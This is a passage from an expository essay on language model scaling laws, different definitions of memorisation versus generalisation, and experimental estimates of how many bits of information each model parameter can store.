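There is a general rule behind this. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, 1 per cent more parameters means 1 per cent fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by about α per cent and raises the data term by about β per cent. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel:

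$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The data term is then α/β times the size term, which makes the whole reducible loss of a compute-optimal model

$$L - E = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

With the refitted exponents, the factor in brackets is 1.95. Now take a smaller model with M parameters and give it infinite data. Its reducible loss is A/M^α, and it can match the compute-optimal model only if this is no larger than the expression above. A cancels, leaving

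$$\frac{N}{M} \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{1/\alpha} \approx 6.8$$

So a model with less than about a seventh of the parameters of a compute-optimal model cannot match the larger model, however much data it is trained on. With DeepMind's original constants, the limit is about a tenth.

The amount of training data needed to match Chinchilla's predicted loss rises steeply as a model gets smaller. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 3.6 trillion tokens, and one with a quarter would need about 29 trillion. A model with a seventh could not match that loss with any amount of data.

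The additive formula assumes, rather than tests, that the size term has the same value however much data there is. If so, some of the loss depends on size and no amount of text will remove it, which would support the first half of the two-part interpretation.

### Testing whether size and data act separately

The assumption of a fixed size term failed in the runs that Videau and colleagues examined at Meta. Their own formula, which they call the Skaling law, puts an outer exponent back:

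$$L(N,D) = E + \left[\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right]^{k}$$

The exponent k couples the two terms unless it equals 1, which gives the 2022 formula. If k is less than 1, more data makes extra parameters more useful. For example, if k is 0.41 and enough data is added to halve the sum in brackets, a small increase in parameters lowers the loss about 1.5 times as much.

They tested the law on two sets of runs. Farseer is a published set of 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens. The team trained the other set, SK-Grid, themselves, with 134 runs of up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens. They fitted each formula to part of a set and predicted the losses of larger runs. These are the average errors, in per cent:

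| What was larger | Farseer, additive | Farseer, coupled | SK-Grid, additive | SK-Grid, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Training text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Both, by a wide margin | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The additive formula's errors are largest, at several per cent, where a model has far too much or far too little text for its size, as one would expect of a formula that leaves out an interaction. The Skaling law's extra constant doesn't fully explain its improvement, since a rival formula with nine constants did worse in nearly every comparison on the full sets.

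The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid, both far from 1. But on the original Chinchilla runs it was about 0.77, and the Skaling law predicted no better overall than the additive one. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each combination of N and D, and poor tuning can hide an interaction. My guess is that the 2022 formula describes DeepMind's runs fairly well, but is less accurate for well-tuned training in general.

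Coupling the size and data terms changes what they mean. Suppose the two terms in brackets are equal and k is 0.41. Infinite data alone would then remove only about 25 per cent of the reducible loss, as would infinite model size alone. The remaining half would disappear only if both were infinite, so it can't be attributed to either one. Under the additive formula, each term would account for exactly half of the reducible loss.

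The catch-up rule still holds, in a new form. The outer exponent doesn't change the best split, and k cancels in the derivation just as A does. But the fitted values of α and β change, which changes the limit. On Farseer, the smallest model that could ever catch up is about a sixteenth of the compute-optimal size under the additive fit, and between a sixth and a seventh under the coupled fit. On SK-Grid, it goes from a ninth to a third. Both formulas therefore imply a limit, but the value of "a seventh" applies only to one set of runs and one equation.

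The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also holds only near the conditions it was fitted to. In the Farseer data, the best ratio fell as compute grew, but the exponents fitted to SK-Grid imply that it should rise. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about ten times beyond the Farseer data, the additive fit puts the best ratio at about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled fit puts it between 20 and 40.

### How certain the constants are

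Even with the right formula, the fitted constants depend partly on how researchers count parameters, which has little to do with what a model can store. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15 per cent from the counts implied by its descriptions of the models. Swapping the two sets barely changed the results, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. But adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters from every model, much as including or excluding embeddings would, moved α, the exponent that sets how fast the size term shrinks, anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481. It also made the best ratio drift as compute grew.

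The choice of runs matters as well. Many teams train all their models at the same number of tokens per parameter, r. Substituting D = rN into the additive formula, with α and β equal, gives

$$L = E + \frac{A + B/r^{\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Only the sum in the numerator affects the loss, so no number of such runs could show how much of that sum comes from size and how much from data. Real exponents differ slightly, which helps a little. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* applies a test for this problem to 24 published sets of runs, and 13 fail. DeepMind's set passes comfortably, with tokens-per-parameter ratios from 0.04 to 341, so its runs are at least suitable for estimating the split between size and data.

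Quite different constants can also fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of real training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. For each set, they fitted the additive formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute predicted to reach a given loss.

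Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure does not find the best possible fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search program that can prove how close a fit is to the best one, and found that the standard fits were 2 to 180 per cent worse. Better fitting would not remove the problem, because on artificial data two fits within 1 per cent of the best still differed by a factor of about 75.

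One reason is that the valleys in the loss are shallow. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that fitting a parabola to each valley, as many companies do, puts the bottom slightly in the wrong place. In the Llama 3 data, this method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent compared with fitting the whole formula. Yet by their estimate, that mistake would waste only 6.5 per cent of the compute. If very different splits give nearly the same loss, it is hard to determine the best split from measured losses.

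The floor is uncertain too. On SK-Grid, the additive fit gives E = 1.75 and the coupled fit gives 1.14. Videau and colleagues explain that a lower floor and a slower decline look alike until models get close to the floor, which none of theirs did. The two fits differ by about 0.6 nats in how they split the loss into irreducible and reducible parts, which is several times larger than any size term in the table of models above. The table's values also extrapolate the formula well beyond the runs it was fitted to, since the 15 trillion tokens in the last row are nearly 50 times the most that any of those runs used.

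### What the size term can show about storage

The fitted laws give some support to the idea that a model's size limits how low its loss can go. Under both formulas, and in every set of runs here, the loss at a given model size approaches a minimum as the amount of text grows, and this minimum is lower for larger models. Without such a limit, a small model trained on enough text would eventually match a large one. But the minimum is a projection to infinite data for one design and one way of training.

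The limit is not necessarily a limit on storage. In Liu and colleagues' account of these same Chinchilla runs, limited depth and limited width both contribute to the size term.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows that the size term can be a very misleading guide to what a model knows. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, so its size term is smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues asked both models factual questions from two sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, without giving them any documents to consult. With five examples in the prompt, Chinchilla answered 31.5 per cent of Natural Questions correctly and Gopher 24.5 per cent. On TriviaQA, Chinchilla scored 73.2 per cent and Gopher 63.6 per cent. Chinchilla could recall more because it had trained on more text. Gopher had not learned as many of the answers from its 300 billion training tokens, however many its parameters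 could have stored.

The size term can't be converted into a number of missing bits, because a model that lacks a fact or a rule incurs extra loss every time the text depends on it. One missing rule of grammar could add as much loss as a million missing birthdays. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the size term is 0.173 nats, or 0.25 bits, per token, which adds up to about 3.7 trillion bits over 15 trillion tokens. That is about thirty times the 128 billion bits that the model's parameters take up at 16 bits each, but it doesn't mean that the model needs another 3.7 trillion bits of storage. To count what a model has stored, an experimenter needs training data whose information content is known in advance.

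## What counts as memorising and what counts as generalising

Measuring what a model has stored also takes a decision about what to count. Suppose a model's training data included all of these:

- the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376
- the word "cat" a thousand times in a row
- a famous speech, copied on thousands of websites
- a private phone number that appears once, on one page
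- a scientist's birthplace, stated in hundreds of different wordings

If the model can produce all five, most people would say it has memorised the speech and the phone number, but would be unsure about the rest. Researchers have three main definitions of memorisation, and nearly every item on the list counts as memorised under some of them but not others.

### Reciting text from a prompt

The simplest test of memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it continues word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs it when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data, picking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes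 "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In their experiments, a model had to reproduce 50 tokens in a row, or about 25 words.

This test needs only the finished model and some of its training text. But a model can also pass it because a passage is easy to guess. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on a different collection of text. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

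Guessing may explain far more of the apparent memorisation in other samples. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) note that a model might continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that name is a common placeholder. They measured how probable each continuation was after other prompts drawn at random from the training data. By their criterion, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that the usual test would label as memorised in the largest OPT and Llama models were common text. Those percentages depend on the cut-offs they chose.

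In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) identified 50-token passages that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages. Whenever they searched the data for a passage's source, they found a near-duplicate that the deletion had missed. When they instead deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model could still complete about 1 per cent of the passages, and a larger share of these were patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So it isn't always clear whether a text was "in" the training data.

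The test can also miss memorisation. A random guess at a seven-digit phone number has a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. A model that gives the correct number a probability of 1 in 100 has plainly learned something about it, but will probably fail the test. The result also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues put retrieved documents in front of the training text and found that some passages stayed extractable in any context, while others became extractable or stopped being extractable.

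### Leaving an example out

The second definition compares models trained with and without a given example. Feldman (2019) introduced it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs such as photographs. His memorisation score is the probability that the model gives an example its training label, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training.

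Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to text:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid x \text{ in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M \mid x \text{ not in training}\big]$$

Here M is the share of tokens in document x that a model predicts correctly. Retraining for every document would take far too much computation, so the study trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any document, roughly 100 models had seen it and 300 had not. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that seeing it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A notice about stock options, which followed a template, scored 0.04.

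This definition excludes whatever a model would have learned anyway, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. Unfortunately, it also excludes the famous speech, because removing one copy leaves thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues found that, among documents with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas extraction becomes more likely with more copies. An experimenter could remove all the copies, but would first have to decide what counts as a copy.

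The two definitions can rank the same strings in opposite orders. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequencies. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed level, the most frequent string was memorised first, after 6 epochs, and the rarest last, after 12. The counterfactual measure reversed the order. The model could learn most of what it needed for the frequent string from other strings, so it took longer to gain anything from the string itself.

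If an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart, less of the German speaker's recital comes from memorising, because a German speaker could have guessed many of the words.

### Counting the bits saved

The third definition uses compression. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about an example beyond what knowing the source of the text would give. A reference model, θ, stands in for the source, and θ̂ is the trained model. If H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, given whatever follows the bar, then

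$$\text{mem}_U(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$$

Nobody can compute shortest descriptions in general. But arithmetic coding turns a model's probability for a text into a file of about −log₂ p bits, and someone with both models can use whichever gives the text the higher probability. The estimate is therefore

$$\text{mem}_U(x) \approx \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\; p(x\mid\theta)\}}{p(x\mid\theta)}$$

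If the reference model assigns equal probability to all 10 million possible phone numbers, encoding the one in the earlier example takes 23.3 bits. If the trained model gives that number a probability of 1 in 100, encoding it takes 6.6 bits. The trained model saves 16.6 bits, so this measure detects a partial memory that the recital test would miss.

How much counts as memorisation depends heavily on the reference model. Morris and colleagues first used random strings, for which they knew the true source exactly. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so every bit saved is memorisation, and this gave them their estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. For real text, they tried two reference models as substitutes for the true source. When the reference was a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset, unintended memorisation fell as the training set of the model being measured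 grew. When the reference was the model with the lowest loss on the test text, which could be a much larger model, unintended memorisation first rose and then fell.

In general, the better the reference model predicts an example, the less counts as memorising. A reference model that can't do arithmetic needs about 100 bits to encode the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, as it would for random digits. A trained model that calculates the answer would then appear to have memorised about 100 bits. If the reference model can do the calculation, the score is near zero, even for a trained model that learned the digits by rote. The formula compares only the two models' probabilities, so the score doesn't depend on how either model arrived at them.

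Real text poses another difficulty because the reference models had trained on a larger collection that included the trained model's data. If a reference model has memorised the phone number, the number will look like common knowledge.

### The five cases under each definition

| Case | Reciting from a prompt | Leaving it out | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | Memorised if the model gives the answer | Memorised only if other training doesn't supply the answer | Memorised only if the reference model can't answer |
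| "cat" a thousand times | Memorised | Not memorised | Almost nothing |
| Famous speech | Memorised | Almost nothing, because other copies remain | Depends on whether the reference model knows it |
| Phone number seen once | Memorised only if it is the model's top choice | Memorised if accuracy on it improves | Memorised, unless the reference model has memorised it too |
| Fact in many wordings | Depends on the wording | Almost nothing, because other wordings remain | Depends on whether the reference model knows it |

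All three definitions have trouble with a fact that appears in many wordings. A model may have learned where a scientist was born and still fail to complete a given sentence about it. The compression measure can count such a fact many times over. If the reference model lacks the fact, each of a hundred wordings might show a saving of 10 bits, or 1,000 bits in total, though the model needs to store the fact only once. Morris and colleagues' rule for adding up examples assumes that the examples are independent once the source is known, but different statements of a fact that the reference model lacks are not independent.

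Which definition to use depends on the question. A publisher worried about copying wants to know whether a model can recite a book, however many copies it trained on. If someone is deciding whether to let a company train on their diary, the relevant question is what difference including it would make to the model. Under the two-part interpretation, size governs how much a model stores. The compression measure is the most useful for studying this because it gives an amount in bits, which we can compare with the number of parameters.

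### Three meanings of generalising

Generalisation has several meanings too. In scaling laws it has the narrowest, which is low loss on new text from the same source as the training text. It can also mean doing well on text from another source, as GPT-2 did on the few passages it completed from a collection it hadn't trained on. Or it can mean applying a rule to new cases, such as working out 2¹⁰¹ after seeing smaller powers of two.

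A model can generalise in one of these senses without the others. For example, a model could store the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in a table. It would make no mistakes on a new test from the same source, but it would need the rule for carrying to add three-digit numbers.

Memorising can lower the loss on new text from the same source. Zhang and colleagues measured how much training on one document improved predictions on another, held-out document. In their most extreme example, the two documents were the same Reuters report under slightly different web addresses, and training on one raised accuracy on the other by 38 percentage points. The gain was 7 points for two newspapers' accounts of the same ice hockey match. The usual test would count these gains as generalising, although each came from remembering a single article.

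Morris and colleagues define generalisation as the information a model holds about the source of its data. This definition is closest to the first meaning, and it covers well-known facts as well as rules. A model that stored thousands of capital cities and birthdays could be generalising in their sense even if it had learned no rules.

### Why remembering single examples can improve accuracy

Until recently most theorists regarded memorising as a failure to generalise. Feldman's 2019 paper gives an argument that the best possible learner would often have to memorise. It concerns classifiers and accuracy on new examples from the same source, and it can be set out in five premises:

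1. Data consist of many subgroups, a few of them common and a great many rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, seen from many angles.
2. A training set of n examples therefore contains many subgroups exactly once.
3. The learner can't work out the right label for such a subgroup from the rest of the data.
4. Remembering the label of the one example helps with new examples from the same subgroup.
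5. A single example doesn't reveal how rare its subgroup is. It may make up about 1/n of the data, so that more examples are likely to turn up, or it may be an outlier that will never be seen again.

A learner that wants to be right about the useful subgroups must therefore remember the outliers as well. Feldman proved that, in his basic model,

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{number of single examples it gets wrong}$$

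where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once.

An example adapted from one of his shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all data come from 500 subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. Each subgroup has a yes-or-no label chosen by coin toss. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of the more common subgroups and 500 of the rare ones will appear exactly once.

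A learner that remembers every label will be wrong on about 34 per cent of new examples, because it has to guess for every subgroup it hasn't seen. A learner that remembers only the labels of subgroups it has seen at least twice will be wrong on about 43 per cent. Almost all of the difference comes from the 184 more common subgroups. Forgetting the other 500 would raise the error rate by only 0.025 percentage points, but the learner cannot identify them.

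Feldman also calculated the effect for frequencies that follow Zipf's law, where the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten equally common labels, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. The lowest possible error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

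Some experiments support this. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect a model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. In one comparison Feldman cites, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7 per cent with such training and 92.8 per cent without it, though private training also adds noise, which could account for some of the loss. Feldman's later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang provide better evidence. Removing memorised examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy, and a model classified some test images correctly only if it had trained on one particular, similar-looking image.

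The third premise is the most open to challenge. It holds for birthplaces, since knowing where one scientist was born barely helps predict where another was, but it fails for powers of two because a model that can multiply doesn't need to remember each answer. The argument also needs many subgroups with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman showed that if every subgroup is either common or extremely rare, forgetting examples that are the only ones from their subgroups barely increases the model's error on new data.

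### When irrelevant details have to be stored

Feldman's learner has to remember labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked whether a learner might have to remember nearly everything about an example, including details with no bearing on the task. They measured this as

$$I(X; M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P)$$

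where X is the dataset, M the model and P a full description of the source. H is now entropy. The formula gives what an observer who already knew the source would learn about the particular dataset by examining the model. Morris and colleagues started from the same quantity and adapted it to single examples.

Irrelevant details might matter, for example, when a learner has only one description of a rare beetle and must recognise the beetle later. The description gives the beetle's colour and length, the date and the weather. The learner can't tell which of these details belong to the species, so it has to keep them all. A second description would let it discard any details that differed.

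In one of the tasks Brown and colleagues analysed, each subgroup fixes a few of an example's d binary features, and the rest are random. Another task resembles language modelling. Each subgroup has its own string of bits, and the learner is given the beginning of the string, with some errors, and must later predict the next bit from a different point in the string. There is no way to tell during training which bit will be needed or which bits are errors. Brown and colleagues proved that, for both tasks, any learner with close to the lowest possible error must store an amount of information proportional to n × d, the size of a dataset of n examples, and that much of this information is irrelevant to the task. In experiments on the first task, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered over 97 per cent of the bits in examples that were alone in their subgroup.

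A model needs to store less as data accumulate. If there are as many equally common subgroups as examples, about 37 per cent of the examples are alone in their subgroup. With enough data, no example is alone, and a far smaller model then does just as well on some of the tasks. Brown and colleagues also assumed that subgroups are independent of one another, which they called a significant simplification for natural language. A description of one beetle, for instance, helps with the next, because a reader learns that weather is never a feature of a species. So the result probably overstates how much irrelevant detail a language model must keep. But it does apply to some cases on the list above, because a learner that sees a phone number once can't tell whether it belongs to a private person or to a shop that people will ask about.

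### Whether the two are opposites

Memorising and generalising are compatible. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks need both, in contrast to what it describes as the long-held view that "generalization begins where memorization ends". A French speaker, for example, has learned rules for most verbs and memorised the irregular ones. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats memorisation as the foundation from which generalisation develops. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a stored table of sums contains no rule for carrying.

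Ghosh and colleagues concluded that a model must memorise some of its training strings to learn a language as well as possible. But some memorising is unnecessary. When they trained less often on strings the model had already learned, it memorised less and usually learned the language better.

In Morris and colleagues' accounting, everything a model holds about its data is either unintended memorisation or generalisation, and the total can't exceed the model's capacity. A full model can therefore gain more of one only by losing some of the other. This is the most plausible basis for the idea that a model short of storage must generalise. If Feldman's argument is right, such a model will also make more errors, mostly on rare subgroups. He cites experiments in which limiting memorisation reduced accuracy most for the less common groups in the data.

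## How many bits a parameter can hold

Random data give the cleanest measure of a model's capacity because they contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. A string of S tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from V possibilities, contains exactly S × log₂ V bits. If a trained model can encode the string in fewer bits, the difference must be stored in its parameters.

No training method can store more than 16 bits per 16-bit parameter. Each parameter has 2¹⁶ possible values, so a model with P of them has at most 2^(16P) possible states. There are 2^B possible datasets of B random bits, and a model that can memorise any of them needs a different state for each, so B can't exceed 16P. Experiments are needed to find out how close real training gets to this limit. The two-part interpretation also depends on the number of bits per parameter staying about the same as models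 grow.

### Perceptrons and recurrent networks

The oldest figure is 2 bits per parameter. It comes from the perceptron, a simple network that multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no. When a perceptron is trained on random patterns labelled by coin tosses, the share of possible labellings it can learn drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none as the number of patterns grows. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines the capacity as the largest number of patterns for which it can still learn half the labellings. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem shows that this number is 2N. Each label is one bit, so N weights hold 2N bits. Elizabeth Gardner's more general 1988 method also covers correlated patterns. A perceptron can learn more of these, but the number is still proportional to N.

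For a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, *Perceptron capacity revisited* (2007) gives a capacity of about 0.83 labels per weight. A one-bit weight therefore holds about 40 per cent as much as a weight that can take any value.

Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a similar task to recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. If a network gets a fraction p of b coin-toss labels right, the number of bits it has stored is

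$$I = b\,\big[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

A network that gets 900 out of 1,000 labels right has stored only 531 bits, because guessing would have got about half of them right. Collins and colleagues searched for the best training settings and the best number of labels at the same time, using hundreds to thousands of training runs for each design. The networks held between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 on average, across several orders of magnitude in size. This consistency surprised them, because it had not been clear that capacity would be proportional to size.

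### Random strings in transformers

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so each string contains 704. The models had 1 to 8 layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each run lasted a million steps with a batch size of 2,048 strings. The models stored small datasets in full. As the datasets grew, the number of bits each model stored levelled off, and the team took the highest value as that model's capacity.

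A model with 8 layers and 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for about 36,000 strings. Across 16 combinations of depth and width, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, with no clear trend as the models got larger. The commonly quoted figure of about 3.6 comes from fitting a line to capacity against size. All these values are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible parameters.

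Those runs used 16-bit precision. In 32-bit precision the average rose to 3.83, so twice the memory held only 9 per cent more.

The published parameter counts match the models' dimensions only if they include the embedding table, which makes up about four-fifths of the smallest model but only 8 per cent of the one with 6.86 million parameters. Yet the two models stored similar amounts per parameter, 3.93 and 3.65 bits. A parameter in the embedding table therefore seems to hold about as much as one elsewhere in the model. This is important to the dispute over linear scaling.

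The runs were also very long. The 6.86-million-parameter model would have processed each string about 57,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill it, but only about 256 times on a dataset of 8 million strings. After training on 8 million strings, one of the larger models had stored little more than half of what it stored from smaller datasets, and Morris and colleagues expected the total to keep rising with more training.

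### Facts in invented biographies

A random string is an odd thing to remember, and people mostly want a model to know facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore wrote biographies of imaginary people, choosing each attribute at random from a fixed list. The information in one biography is the sum of the logarithms of the lists' lengths:

| Attribute | Possibilities | Bits |
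|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model also has to learn which people exist. There are 160 million possible names, so in a dataset of a million people each name adds log₂(160 million / 1 million), or about 7.3 bits. With the names included, the whole dataset contains about 55 million bits.

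Each attribute had 50 sentence templates, so the same fact appeared in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li ignored the loss on the wording and summed only the loss on the tokens that gave names and attributes. If a model had narrowed a birth city down to two equally likely candidates, its loss on the city would be 1 bit, and they would count the other 6.64 of the 7.64 bits as stored.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports experiments on GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in any wording, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about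 1 bit per parameter.

At 1,000 exposures, the design of the network hardly mattered. Even a transformer without its MLPs, the parts of each layer that work on one token at a time, held about 2 bits per parameter. Models that use only a few of their parameters for each token came fairly close. At 100 exposures, however, GPT-2 held up to 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs, and removing the MLPs reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5. These design choices seem to affect how quickly a model stores facts more than how many it can eventually hold.

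Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the parameters of trained models to fewer bits. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on how much knowledge the models stored, so an 8-bit parameter can hold 2 bits of knowledge, a quarter of the absolute limit. Rounding to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggested that training models to account for the rounding might give better results.

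The models could also use much of this knowledge. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse at this than at completing the original sentences, by a factor of about 1.2.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the figure of 2 bits per parameter to predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believed to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This prediction needs some caution because it assumes that those sources, which they put at 20.5 billion words, contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. It also assumes that the model sees every fact about 1,000 times in training, with little low-value text taking up capacity.

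### Real facts and unequal repetition

Studies of real facts have usually counted whole facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) reports that a model with 55 million parameters could store a million facts at 80 per cent accuracy, and one with 160 million could store 7 million. It describes the relation as linear, but the line doesn't pass through zero, because the larger model could store seven times as many facts with only about three times as many parameters.

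Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, took facts from a table of 10 million real companies, with fields such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with 95 per cent accuracy. Capacity grew linearly with non-embedding parameters. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

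The models learned almost nothing to that standard in fewer than about 35 epochs. Capacity then rose with more training until around 1,000 epochs, where it levelled off. The team fitted a curve to estimate the limit, then trained a model for 3,000 epochs on 10 per cent more facts than the limit allowed. It still failed to learn them all, which suggests the limit was real, at least for their way of training.

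Lu and colleagues found the same straight line with facts from Wikidata, a public database. By extrapolating it, they estimated that memorising all 15 billion of its facts in 100 epochs would take a trillion non-embedding parameters, or about 67 per fact. If each fact contains 20 bits, as it would with a million equally likely answers, this is only 0.3 bits per parameter, much less than in the biographies. However, the training was well short of saturation, and the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a thousand.

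Some facts also appear in real text far more often than others. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, imitated this with 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, making each string's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. In their 12-layer runs, by my arithmetic, the most common string would have appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. They counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90 per cent of its bits. The number of memorised strings grew in proportion to the number of parameters, with the models storing 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.

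Memorising a string does not always take 1,000 exposures. Rarer strings, which the models usually learned later in training, needed fewer exposures than common ones. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, the models learned the new set faster than they had learned the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single exposure. Practice apparently made the models better at memorising in general, though they forgot the old strings in the process.

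### Why the figures differ

| Study | Material | Exposures of each item | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Coin-toss labels | Up to millions of updates | Information in the answers | about 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Tens of thousands at the plateau | All bits saved | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 1,000 | Bits saved on names and attributes | 2 |
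| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | 100 | Bits saved on names and attributes | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bit strings | About 42 to 4.2 million | Strings with 90% of bits right | 0.5 to 1 |

The estimates differ partly because the papers count bits differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted 100 bits for each memorised string, although by Collins and colleagues' formula a string at 90 per cent accuracy is worth only about 53. But Nguyen and colleagues counted nothing for strings just below the threshold, where Morris and colleagues would have counted every bit saved. Allen-Zhu and Li left out any capacity used for sentence templates. When they gave each person a single fixed biography, storage fell slightly, which they attributed to models memorising the sentences.

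The choice of which parameters to count can change the result almost as much. The biographies used only 3,275 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li excluded the unused rows of the embedding table. This reduced their count for the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. If they had counted every row, 2 bits per parameter would have become 1.4.

The number of exposures explains the difference between 1 and 2 bits per parameter in the biographies, and is probably part of the reason the figure for rare strings is low. Tuning also matters. Nguyen and colleagues used one learning rate for models of all sizes, and their largest models failed to converge, whereas Collins and colleagues used a search program to choose their settings. Numerical precision matters least, as long as each parameter has at least 8 bits.

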